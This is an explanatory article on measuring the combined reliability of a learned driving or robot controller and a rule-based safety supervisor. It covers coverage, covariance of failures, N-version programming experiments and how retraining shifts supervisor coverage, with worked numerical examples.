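# Measuring the joint reliability of a learned controller and a rule-based supervisor

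## The controller, the supervisor and the events to count

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers use such controllers in cars, drones and robot arms, where a wrong action can injure someone. Engineers therefore often add a simpler component, the supervisor, which checks the machine's state against fixed rules and overrides the controller when an accident is near. The joint reliability of the two depends on how often the machine has an accident while both are running, so measuring it requires first deciding which events to count.

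Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, built a simple example in a driving simulator. A single deep network drives the car, from sensor data to motion control, with no separate planning stage that another component could inspect. The supervisor uses a lidar (a laser scanner that maps the distances to nearby objects), which the network does not use. It compares two successive scans to work out how fast the car is closing on whatever is ahead, and triggers emergency braking when the gap is shorter than the car needs to stop. A car travelling at speed v and decelerating at a needs a distance of v²/2a, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take hold. At the simulated car's top speed of 50 km/h and a deceleration of 8 m/s², v²/2a is about 12 metres.

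The rule has to act well before contact. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. A controller failure is therefore the action that would lead to a crash if there were no supervisor, and it happens before the crash.

The design is used in production cars. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI stack for core driving with a parallel "classical" safety stack. Outside vehicles, *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into runtime guards on learned robot controllers.

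### Why engineers separate the two parts

A neural network has no explicit design that an engineer could check against a specification. It also changes often, because manufacturers train it further on data from their fleets, whereas established safety practice is to make few changes and keep a clear record of each. The supervisor avoids both problems if it stays small. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a component so simple and thoroughly analysed that one can plausibly claim it has no faults.

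In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue against installing a second copy of the controller instead of a supervisor. A copy may keep the car running when hardware breaks, but it leaves engineers with the same unverifiable component as before. The two copies may also fail together from one cause. If the engineers make them different to prevent this, they need a way to decide between two complex channels that disagree.

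Hobbs and colleagues add a practical advantage, which is that engineers need not verify the safety mechanism again each time the controller changes. This is true if a mathematical proof shows that the mechanism keeps the vehicle within a set of safe states whatever the controller requests. The proof relies on a model of the vehicle, however, and no longer holds when the real vehicle differs too much from that model. Such a proof also doesn't apply to a supervisor whose performance is a percentage measured in tests.

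Simplicity also has drawbacks. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a plain laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it should only slow a little. A car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that a supervisor can treat the network as a black box as long as other sensors reveal the state of the world, but that for some vision tasks only another neural network can reveal it. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a supervisor where a simple controller could do the whole job, since the supervisor adds cost and more parts that can fail.

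### Names, and two ways to intervene

Several fields arrived at this architecture separately and gave it different names. In control engineering, the best known is Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a small rover with a camera and a lidar. The paper describes three parts: a high-performance but untrusted controller, a safe controller that typically performs a halt or some other basic manoeuvre, and a safety monitor that chooses between them. Aerospace engineers call the approach runtime assurance. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, the usual term is shielding. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a monitor takes the current state and a proposed action and returns yes or no, with a fallback policy in reserve. In software reliability, Popov and Strigini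 (2010) use the terms "primary" and "checker" in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*. Their checker only raises an alarm, and their model does not cover how the rest of the system responds. Some papers include the braking in the "safety monitor" and others do not, which changes what a success rate for the monitor measures.

Supervisors differ more substantially in how they intervene. A Simplex supervisor passes the controller's command through unchanged until the vehicle nears the edge of the safe set, then switches to the fallback, such as full braking. Some designs return control as soon as the danger is over, while others let the simpler controller finish the trip. Other supervisors instead filter every command. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands that keep the vehicle in the safe set, the one closest to the controller's.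 If the network commands full throttle behind a slow lorry, a switching supervisor allows it for a while and then brakes hard, whereas a filter reduces the throttle progressively as the gap shrinks. Filtering gives a smoother ride but requires more computation and is harder to design.

Interventions are easier to count when the supervisor switches control than when it filters commands, because each takeover has a start and an end. A filter may alter thousands of commands slightly in one trip, so a count of its interventions means little unless the minimum change that counts as one is stated.

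### The outcomes of a run

A run may be a trip, or any stretch of operation short enough to contain at most one accident. Classifying a run requires knowing both what happened with the supervisor active and what would have happened without it.

| Without the supervisor | What the supervisor does | With the supervisor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | Does not intervene | No accident | Safe |
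| No accident | Intervenes | No accident | False alarm |
| No accident | Intervenes | Accident | False alarm with an induced accident |
| Accident | Intervenes, and the recovery works | No accident | Mitigated |
| Accident | Does not intervene | Accident | Unmitigated accident (missed) |
| Accident | Intervenes too late or in the wrong way | Accident | Unmitigated accident (failed recovery) |

A false alarm is an intervention, or an alert that would trigger one, when the controller would have stayed safe. An induced accident is one that the intervention itself causes, for instance when the car brakes hard for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it. One case does not fit neatly into any row. The car brakes for a pedestrian whom the controller would have hit, and is then struck from behind. The supervisor caused this collision, but there would have been an accident without the supervisor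 too. It is simplest to count the run as an unmitigated accident and record the severity separately, so that no accident is counted twice.

The first column is a counterfactual, a course of events that did not take place. On the road, a mitigated accident and a harmless false alarm look the same, because in both the car brakes sharply and hits nothing. They differ only in the first column, which is sometimes easy to fill in. Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller in this case was an unconscious human, so there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The answer is much less certain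 when a pedestrian at the kerb might have stepped back, or a network might have braked half a second later.

A simulator allows a nearly direct answer because it can run the same trip twice. Terrosi and colleagues recorded each trip without the supervisor and then replayed the controller's actions with it. They logged all alerts but enabled the brakes only for the last two seconds before a known crash, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the original hazard. This restriction isolates the supervisor's effect on that crash, but it also excludes induced accidents. A trip on a public road cannot be repeated, so analysts have to reconstruct the second run from recorded data and a model of how everybody would have behaved.

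A supervisor's log is a good source for how often it intervened but a poor one for the accidents in the fifth row, because a hazard that the supervisor fails to detect leaves no entry. In its main experiments, where interventions stayed at or below 0.5%, *LabGuard* took the number of rule violations from the safety layer's own log. A check independent of that layer covered only one controlled test, on pouring.

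### Demands, rates and coverage

A demand is a situation that the system must handle correctly, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. For the supervisor, a demand is a situation in which it ought to act. A component's probability of failure per demand is the chance that it fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. The operational profile is the set of probabilities of the different demands in real use.

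The profile can change a score a great deal. Suppose that a controller fails once in a million ordinary demands but once in a thousand demands where a pedestrian steps out, and that the pedestrian demands make up 1% of the total. Its failure probability per demand is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In a city where pedestrian demands make up 5% of the total, the same controller has a failure probability of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

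Safety targets are usually set per hour or per kilometre, so a failure probability per demand must be multiplied by the rate of demands before it can be compared with them. With two demands per kilometre and an average speed of 30 km/h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per demand becomes 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one with a probability of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

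The supervisor's main score is coverage, the probability of a safe outcome given a controller failure. This is a conditional probability, P(safe | failure), equal to P(safe and failure) divided by P(failure). The estimate from a set of test runs is the number of mitigated runs divided by the number of runs in which the controller would have crashed. The miss rate is one minus coverage. Safe runs and false alarms affect neither figure.

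The denominator of a false alarm rate is the number of occasions on which the controller was safe, and the unit of counting often differs from that of coverage too. Terrosi and colleagues counted coverage per crash, with at most one crash in a run, but false alarms could occur at any of the ten simulation steps in each second. At ten steps a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step comes to about 36 false alarms in an hour of driving, though several in a row may belong to one braking event.

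Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B). Low sun that dazzles a camera may leave a lidar unaffected, but heavy spray can degrade both, and the supervisor is then weakest in the same conditions that cause the controller to fail. When one cause, such as a shared sensor or a wrong requirement, makes both components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Separate sensors remove some of these causes, but some dependence still comes from the architecture. Popov and Strigini note that the checker receives a situation together with the primary's response to it, so the checker's profile of demands depends on which primary it is checking.

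The word "coverage" has two meanings in this literature. Popov and Strigini use it to mean detection coverage, the probability that the checker flags a failure, given that the failure occurs. This probability can be below 1 even when the checker has no bugs. In their example, a program computes sines, and one of the checker's rules flags any result above 1. That rule catches an output of 1.2 but misses an output of 0.3 when the right answer is 0.9. Similarly, a braking rule that measures only the gap ahead gives no alarm when the car drifts sideways into another lane.

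Coverage in the full sense also requires the recovery to succeed, so it equals detection coverage multiplied by the probability of a successful recovery given detection. If a supervisor detects 98% of controller failures and 90% of those detections end safely, its coverage is 88.2%. The miss rate is then 11.8%, nearly six times the 2% of failures that go undetected. Recovery is often harder than detection. Törngren and colleagues observe that a car that simply stops in the left lane of a motorway, or in a tunnel, may have exchanged one danger for another. Their supervisor must instead bring the car to what the driving-automation standards call a minimal risk condition, which can require moving to the side of the road.

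With these definitions, the accidents of the whole system are the controller failures that the supervisor did not mitigate plus the induced accidents. Suppose that a fleet drives a million kilometres with both components active, and analysts find 3 induced accidents and 100 controller failures, of which the supervisor mitigated 88. The system failed 12 + 3 = 15 times, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per kilometre. These counts can be added because they all come from the same pair of components on the same roads. Before release, developers rarely have such a record. They may have a failure rate for the controller from one set of tests and a coverage figure for the supervisor from another, perhaps measured with an older controller or a different mix of traffic. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the supervisor's miss rate may then not give the accident rate of the pair.

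## Why two component scores do not determine the system's failure rate

Leave induced accidents aside for the moment. The system then fails exactly when the controller fails and the supervisor does not turn that failure into a safe outcome, so

system failure rate = controller failure rate × (1 − coverage).

This equation only restates the definition of conditional probability and does not assume independence. For the fleet with 100 controller failures in a million kilometres and a coverage of 0.88, it gives 10⁻⁴ × 0.12 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ unmitigated accidents per kilometre, or the 12 accidents per million kilometres that the analysts had already counted.

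A team with such a record hardly needs the equation. Before release, the coverage figure has to come from other tests, and the calculated failure rate is wrong if the supervisor does better or worse in those tests than it would on the failures this controller produces in real use. Popov and Strigini derived the size of this error.

### The covariance term

Q(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, θ(x) is the probability that the controller fails on x, and C(x) is the supervisor's coverage on x. Popov and Strigini derive the result for detection coverage and note that the reasoning for recovery is much the same.

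Popov and Strigini treat the program as a random draw from all the programs that the development process could have delivered, and θ(x) is the share of these that fail on x. This share can lie between 0 and 1 even if each program always responds to x in the same way. For a neural network, the population might be all the networks that one training procedure would yield from different random starting weights. θ(x) can also lie between 0 and 1 because, in practice, x tends to stand for a class of similar demands, such as pedestrians stepping out at night, and the controller mishandles only some of them.

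On demand x, the system fails with probability θ(x)(1 − C(x)). Averaging over all demands with the weights Q(x), and writing E for such an average, gives

P(system failure) = E[θ(1 − C)] = E[θ] − E[θC].

The average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. The difference between them is the covariance, Cov(θ, C) = E[θC] − E[θ]E[C]. It is positive if C tends to be high on the demands where θ is high, and negative if C tends to be low there. Replacing E[θC] with E[θ]E[C] + Cov(θ, C) gives

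P(system failure) = E[θ](1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C).

The first term is the product of the two average scores, and the second corrects it by subtracting the covariance. When the supervisor is weakest where the controller fails most, the covariance is negative, so subtracting it raises the failure probability above the product. The product overestimates the failure probability when the supervisor is strongest there.

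The covariance can be positive or negative. Spray or fog that degrades camera and lidar together lowers C on the same demands where it raises θ. Darkness raises θ for a controller that relies on a camera, but a lidar supplies its own light and works about as well at night as by day. Because the sign is unknown in advance, Popov and Strigini conclude that the product without the covariance is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

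### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of demands are easy and 10% are hard. On easy demands the controller fails with probability 0.001 and the supervisor's coverage is 0.95. On hard demands the controller fails with probability 0.02 and coverage is 0.40. In a million demands, this is what happens:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Controller failures | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
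| Mitigated | 855 | 800 | 1,655 |
| Unmitigated accidents | 45 | 1,200 | 1,245 |

The controller's average failure probability is 0.0029. The supervisor's coverage, averaged over demands, is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. The naive product is 0.0029 × (1 − 0.895) = 0.0003045, or about 305 accidents in a million demands. The true figure is 0.001245, about four times as large. The covariance between the controller's failure probability and the supervisor's coverage is −0.00094, which is small compared with coverages of 0.95 and 0.40 but about three times the naive product in magnitude.

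The supervisor's true coverage is 1,655 out of 2,900, or 0.57. The figure of 0.895 weights hard demands at 10%, their share of all demands. But coverage is a proportion of controller failures, and hard demands produce 69% of those. Weighting the two classes by failures gives 0.31 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.40, or 0.57.

Adding up the coverage estimated for each class of demands, weighted by how often each class occurs, does not give the system's coverage, even if every class figure and the operational profile are correct. Popov and Strigini explain that this mistake is tempting because testers commonly divide the demands into classes.

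The naive product can also overestimate the probability of system failure. If coverage is 0.89 on easy demands and 0.94 on hard ones, the average over demands is still 0.895 and the naive product is still 0.0003045, but the system fails with probability 0.000219. Two supervisors with the same average coverage, working with the same controller, can therefore differ almost sixfold in the accidents they let through.

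The supervisor's coverage is also undefined on any demand where the controller never fails, because coverage is conditional on a controller failure. If a tester assumes a value there to average over all demands, that value affects E[C] and therefore the naive product, but not the true accident rate, because θ(x) is zero on that demand.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

C(x) depends on the controller as well as the supervisor. Several wrong responses to the same demand are usually possible, and a supervisor may catch one and miss another. When a pedestrian steps into the road, for example, one network might brake too late and keep straight on, and a rule that monitors the gap ahead would trigger emergency braking. Another network might swerve into the next lane, where the road ahead is clear but a cyclist is alongside. The gap ahead opens up, so the rule never triggers. The supervisor's coverage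 on this demand is therefore near 1 with the first network and near 0 with the second.

Popov and Strigini express this with a function L(x, y), the probability that a controller drawn from the population gives response y to demand x. The supervisor's coverage on x is an average over the wrong responses, with weights taken from L. Without a controller or a population of controllers, there are no weights, so they hold that the coverage of a checker cannot be defined in isolation. If the operational profile or the mix of controller faults changes, coverage can in principle move to any value between 0 and 1, so a retrained controller may need a new coverage figure.

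*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports Ammann and Knight's test of a simple protection, which was to run a failed program again on a slightly altered input. The probability that the second attempt also failed ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on which fault had caused the first failure. The protection's coverage, the probability that the second attempt succeeded, therefore ranged from 1% to 100% because of the faults alone, since the protection was the same each time.

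This affects any team that causes faults deliberately (fault injection) because it cannot wait for natural failures. Popov and Strigini compare two uses of fault injection. In one, engineers expose a computer to radiation that is stronger than the natural background but has the same mix of particles and the same spatial distribution. Faults arrive faster, but there is no reason to think the checker will catch a different proportion of them. This proportion, the coverage, should therefore hold in service, unless the beam is so strong that a second particle strikes before the computer has recovered from the first. Engineers can check for that by measuring the fault frequency and the recovery time.

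In the other use, experimenters insert typical programming mistakes into a product and count how many its defences tolerate. The inserted mistakes may not resemble those the developers left behind, so the coverage measured for one kind may be unrelated to the coverage for the other. Some experimenters distrust the figures but still use them to rank products. Popov and Strigini reject this as well, because the best product could do worst with the inserted mistakes.

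Testing a driving supervisor by corrupting the network's camera images may help find bugs in the supervisor. But the resulting estimate of coverage is only as good as the argument that the corrupted images make the network fail in the same ways, and in the same proportions, as it does on real roads.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Popov and Strigini took their method from an older dispute about systems whose components do the same job. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a machine runs the versions in parallel, and a vote decides the output. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs into the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 and into railway signalling around Gothenburg.

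*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. The task, which originally came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections, check them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

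Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. They ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. For each case, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had undergone several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

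Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 of the million cases, just under 1%. If failures had been independent at these individual rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations, was 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

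Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. This fault made two or more programs fail together only eight times. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

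About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One of Knight and Leveson's hypotheses was that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes. They did not think the specification caused the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Studying at the same university did not explain them either, because the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

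The experiment was limited to short programs, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson restricted their conclusion to the application they had used. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

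Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress a less often quoted result of the experiment, that voting among three of the 27 programs was, on average, about ten times as reliable as using one. Every controlled experiment they knew of had also found multi-version systems more reliable, on average, than single versions. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain does not justify a claim about any particular trio.

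### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee published an explanation before the experiment appeared in print. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagined a large population of programmers, any of whom could have written the program. For each demand x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that fail on x, which later authors call the difficulty of the demand.

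Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one influence the other. On a given demand x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². At this level they are independent. Over the whole operational profile, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty across demands, is never negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independence would predict. The two probabilities are equal only if every demand that can occur in use is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

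They illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin shows tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin shows tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. If one coin shows tails, the second condition is more likely, and so is tails on the other coin. Similarly, one program's failure is evidence that the demand was difficult.

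The difference is small for the coins because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together, but in software it can be large. Littlewood and colleagues construct an example in which every program correctly handles a demand that makes up 99% of use. Nearly all the failures come from two other demands, which together account for 0.85% of use. 60% of the programs fail on one and 70% fail on the other. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be about 0.000034, but the true value is 0.0037, roughly 110 times as high. When the first program fails, the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

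Eckhardt and Lee point out that variation in difficulty breaks independence even when failure rates are low. A good program typically fails on only a few unusual demands. If other good programs fail on the same ones, the difficulty is near zero for almost all demands and high for a few. In one of their hypothetical populations, the average program fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. A majority vote among five programs reduces this by a factor of about a hundred, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Getting below 10⁻⁹ would take seventeen programs, instead of the five that the formula predicts.

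Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the probability that one program of each kind fails is

E[θA θB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

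Popov and Strigini's equation has the same form, with the supervisor's miss rate on each demand, 1 − C(x), in place of θB(x). The covariance changes sign because a high miss rate means low coverage.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the demands that are difficult under one method are easy under the other, the pair is more reliable than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for the Knight–Leveson programs and a negative one for programs from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. They do expect a pair from two different methods to be more reliable than a pair from a single method, as long as the individual programs are equally reliable.

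All these results concern averages over programs that might have been written. The formula also holds for two specific programs whose behaviour is completely known, with every θ equal to 0 or 1. The covariance then reflects how much the two programs fail on the same demands. A particular pair can be much better or much worse than the average, and it is impossible to tell which from its development history alone.

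### Does a simple supervisor fail differently?

The supervisor and the controller do different tasks, which may be a reason to expect them to make different errors. A driving network interprets a scene and plans a path, whereas a braking rule compares a distance with a speed. Wasserman and Blum argued in 1997 that when a software checker does something essentially different from the program it checks, "we would expect few correlated errors". Popov and Strigini agree that the difference is worth pursuing, but observe that equally reasonable intuitions about N-version programming had turned out to be wrong.

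Even a small share of correlated errors can make the joint failure rate too high. If two components each fail once in a thousand demands and share one in a hundred of their failures, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, which is ten times the rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates.

The argument also deals only with mistakes in building the supervisor. A supervisor with no mistakes in its code still misses whatever its rules leave out, and those gaps may coincide with the difficult demands. For example, the network may misjudge a piece of tyre lying on the road because such objects were rare in its training data and fill only a few pixels. The supervisor's lidar may miss the tyre because most of the beams pass over it, or its rule may ignore returns near the ground to avoid braking for every bump. The object is difficult for both components even though they use different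 physics and different logic.

Separate sensors reduce correlation between physical faults, such as two instruments breaking down together. Littlewood and colleagues recommend them for that purpose, but say they do not guarantee that design faults are independent. They treat a system with separate sensors like any other that combines two different methods, where a claim of low correlation needs positive evidence.

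van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, had an unusual opportunity to collect such evidence. A programming contest had produced thousands of programs written to the same specifications, and they applied simple checks to the programs' outputs. The checks were most effective on unreliable programs. On the more reliable ones they brought relatively little benefit compared with other, more expensive measures, above all running several different versions. A likely reason is that bad programs often produce absurd results, which a simple rule can recognise, while the remaining errors of good programs look plausible.

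Contest programs differ greatly from driving networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but its direction matters when planning a test. A poor controller is convenient for measuring coverage because it fails often. If the pattern found by van der Meulen and colleagues also holds for machines, the measured coverage will be too high for the better controller that goes on sale.

Supervisors can still be worth using. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment with a recovery block, in which a test checks the result of a primary program and a second program takes over if the test fails. The combination masked about 70% of the failures that the primary program would have had alone. The experimenters measured this figure on the complete system, so it already includes the effect of any dependence between the components.

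### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Some statements need no knowledge of the dependence at all. Take two symmetric channels, either of which can keep the system safe, with failure probabilities pA and pB. Both cannot fail more often than the more reliable one fails, so the joint probability is at most the smaller of pA and pB. It also cannot be less than pA + pB − 1, because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. Hence

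max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(pA, pB).

For reliable channels the lower limit is zero and the interval is wide. If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.0005, the joint failure probability lies between 0 and 0.0005. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, one thousandth of the upper limit. The two programs that ignored the 180° angle reached the upper limit for that fault, since every case in which it made the better program fail also made the other one fail.

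Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000) that research had found no simple way to bound the correlation between two channels. They conclude that assessors must evaluate the two-channel system as a whole. Littlewood and Rushby add that even knowing both channels' failure probabilities exactly would not be enough to determine the system's failure probability without the covariance. However, one channel's failure probability can be multiplied by the probability that the other contains any fault.

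Dividing the demands into classes recovers part of the missing information. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues propose multiplying the two failure probabilities within each class, then averaging the products, weighted by how often each class occurs. They expect failures within a class usually to be positively correlated also, so the true joint probability will tend to be higher than this average. A regulator can therefore treat the average as the lowest joint failure probability a manufacturer may claim.

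In the worked example, treating all demands as one class gave a system failure probability of 0.0003045, and separating easy from hard demands gave 0.001245. The second figure is exact only if the 0.40 coverage for hard demands is a proportion of this controller's failures. Suppose instead that it is an average over two equally common kinds of hard demand. In heavy rain the controller fails with probability 0.035 and coverage is 0.25, while in low sun the controller fails with probability 0.005 and coverage is 0.55. The class averages are still 0.02 and 0.40, but the system now fails with probability 0.00147. Dividing the classes further may reveal more of the covariance, but it leaves fewer test failures per class from which to estimate coverage.

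If the supervisor causes no accidents, the system fails only when the controller fails, so its failure rate is at most the controller's, which is 0.0029 per demand in the example. Knowing that the supervisor's coverage averages 0.895 over demands does not lower this limit, because the corresponding average miss rate, 0.105, is higher than 0.0029. Average coverage alone would guarantee an improvement only if it exceeded 0.9971, which would put the average miss rate below the controller's failure rate.

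## How retraining the controller changes the supervisor's coverage

Manufacturers retrain a learned controller many times, while the supervisor usually stays as it is. Suppose that a fixed supervisor stops 90% of a car's frontal failures, in which the controller is about to hit something ahead, and 20% of its side failures, such as a drift into the next lane. Three successive versions of the controller each drive 10,000 trips, with these results:

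| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal controller failures | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Side controller failures | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Mitigated | 76 | 13 | 15 |
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.375 |
| Crashes with the supervisor active | 24 | 17 | 25 |
| Crashes predicted from version 1's coverage | 24 | 7.2 | 9.6 |

Version 2 has 70 fewer frontal failures than version 1 and the same number of side failures. Coverage falls from 0.76 to 0.43 because most of the remaining failures are side failures, which the supervisor seldom stops. The car is still safer, with 17 crashes instead of 24. Version 3 has ten more side failures than version 2. Without the supervisor, it would crash 60% less often than version 1, but with the supervisor it crashes 25 times, once more than version 1. A team that reused the old coverage of 0.76 would expect version 3 to crash 9.6 times.

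The supervisor stops the same share of each kind of failure before and after retraining, but its overall coverage changes because retraining changes the mix of the controller's failures. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "coverage shift" in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. In the covariance formula, retraining changes θ(x) but not C(x).

### When a better controller makes the car less safe

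On average, each frontal failure in the example leads to 0.1 crashes and each side failure to 0.8. Removing 70 frontal failures therefore prevents 7 crashes, but adding 10 side failures causes 8 more. One new side failure adds as many crashes as removing eight frontal failures prevents.

The same comparison works with the two overall scores, the controller's failure rate and the supervisor's miss rate. Retraining makes the pair safer only if it reduces the failure rate by a larger factor than it increases the miss rate. Version 2 fails 3.3 times less often than version 1, while the miss rate grows by a factor of 2.4, from 0.24 to 0.57, so the pair is safer. Version 3 fails 2.5 times less often than version 1, but the miss rate grows by a factor of 2.6, so the pair is slightly less safe than with version 1.

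Removing controller failures can lower the supervisor's coverage, but it cannot make the pair less safe, because a demand that the controller handles correctly cannot end in an unmitigated accident. Retraining can make the pair less safe if it adds failures of a kind that the supervisor covers poorly. According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement to a component is guaranteed in advance to help only if it makes the component correct on some demands where it used to fail and does not make it fail on any demand where it used to be correct. Their counterexample is a fix to the primary program that removes a bug whose failures the checker detected but introduces a new bug that the checker misses.

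Their model also implies that when a supervised controller is retrained, its remaining wrong responses must not become harder for the supervisor to catch. If the network used to brake too late for a pedestrian and now wrongly swerves instead, the number of failures is unchanged, but the supervisor may no longer catch this one.

The guarantee also assumes that the retrained car meets the same demands as before and that the supervisor causes no accidents. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger the supervisor's emergency braking. Retraining could then make the car less safe even if it removes failures and adds none.

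Retraining a network is unlikely to meet all these conditions. Training adjusts weights that affect the network's behaviour in many situations at once, whereas a programmer fixes a bug by editing a few lines. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes retraining a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft on inputs that had made it fail. The new network was safer and taxied better. But the paper warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones, so its retraining method balances learning from the failures against preserving existing performance.

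### Five checkpoints of a driving network

Terrosi and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on measuring coverage once in simulation and then testing only the controller after each retraining. This shortcut depends on coverage staying constant. The researchers had found no earlier study of how training a controller affects its supervisor, and ran one with their simulated car.

Controllers C1 to C5 are versions of the same network, saved at five points during reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each of the 150 starting positions in CARLA's city had a route through 15 other places. Combining these routes with four traffic conditions and four random seeds produced 2,400 scenarios. The default traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Every controller drove each scenario without the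 supervisor until it crashed or arrived. Replaying the same actions with the supervisor then tested whether it would have prevented the crash.

C2 and C5 were the two best controllers. The table gives crashes per kilometre, with the figure for C2 first in each cell.

| Traffic | Controller alone | Coverage | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
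| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the supervisor and more often with it. The reversal was largest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the supervisor but 18% more often with it. The controller's failure rate fell by a factor of 1.35, but the supervisor's miss rate rose from 0.25 to 0.40, a factor of 1.6.

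The vehicle with C5 crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the four conditions. Multiplying C5's failure rates by the miss rates measured with C2 gives 0.107, which is 39% too low.

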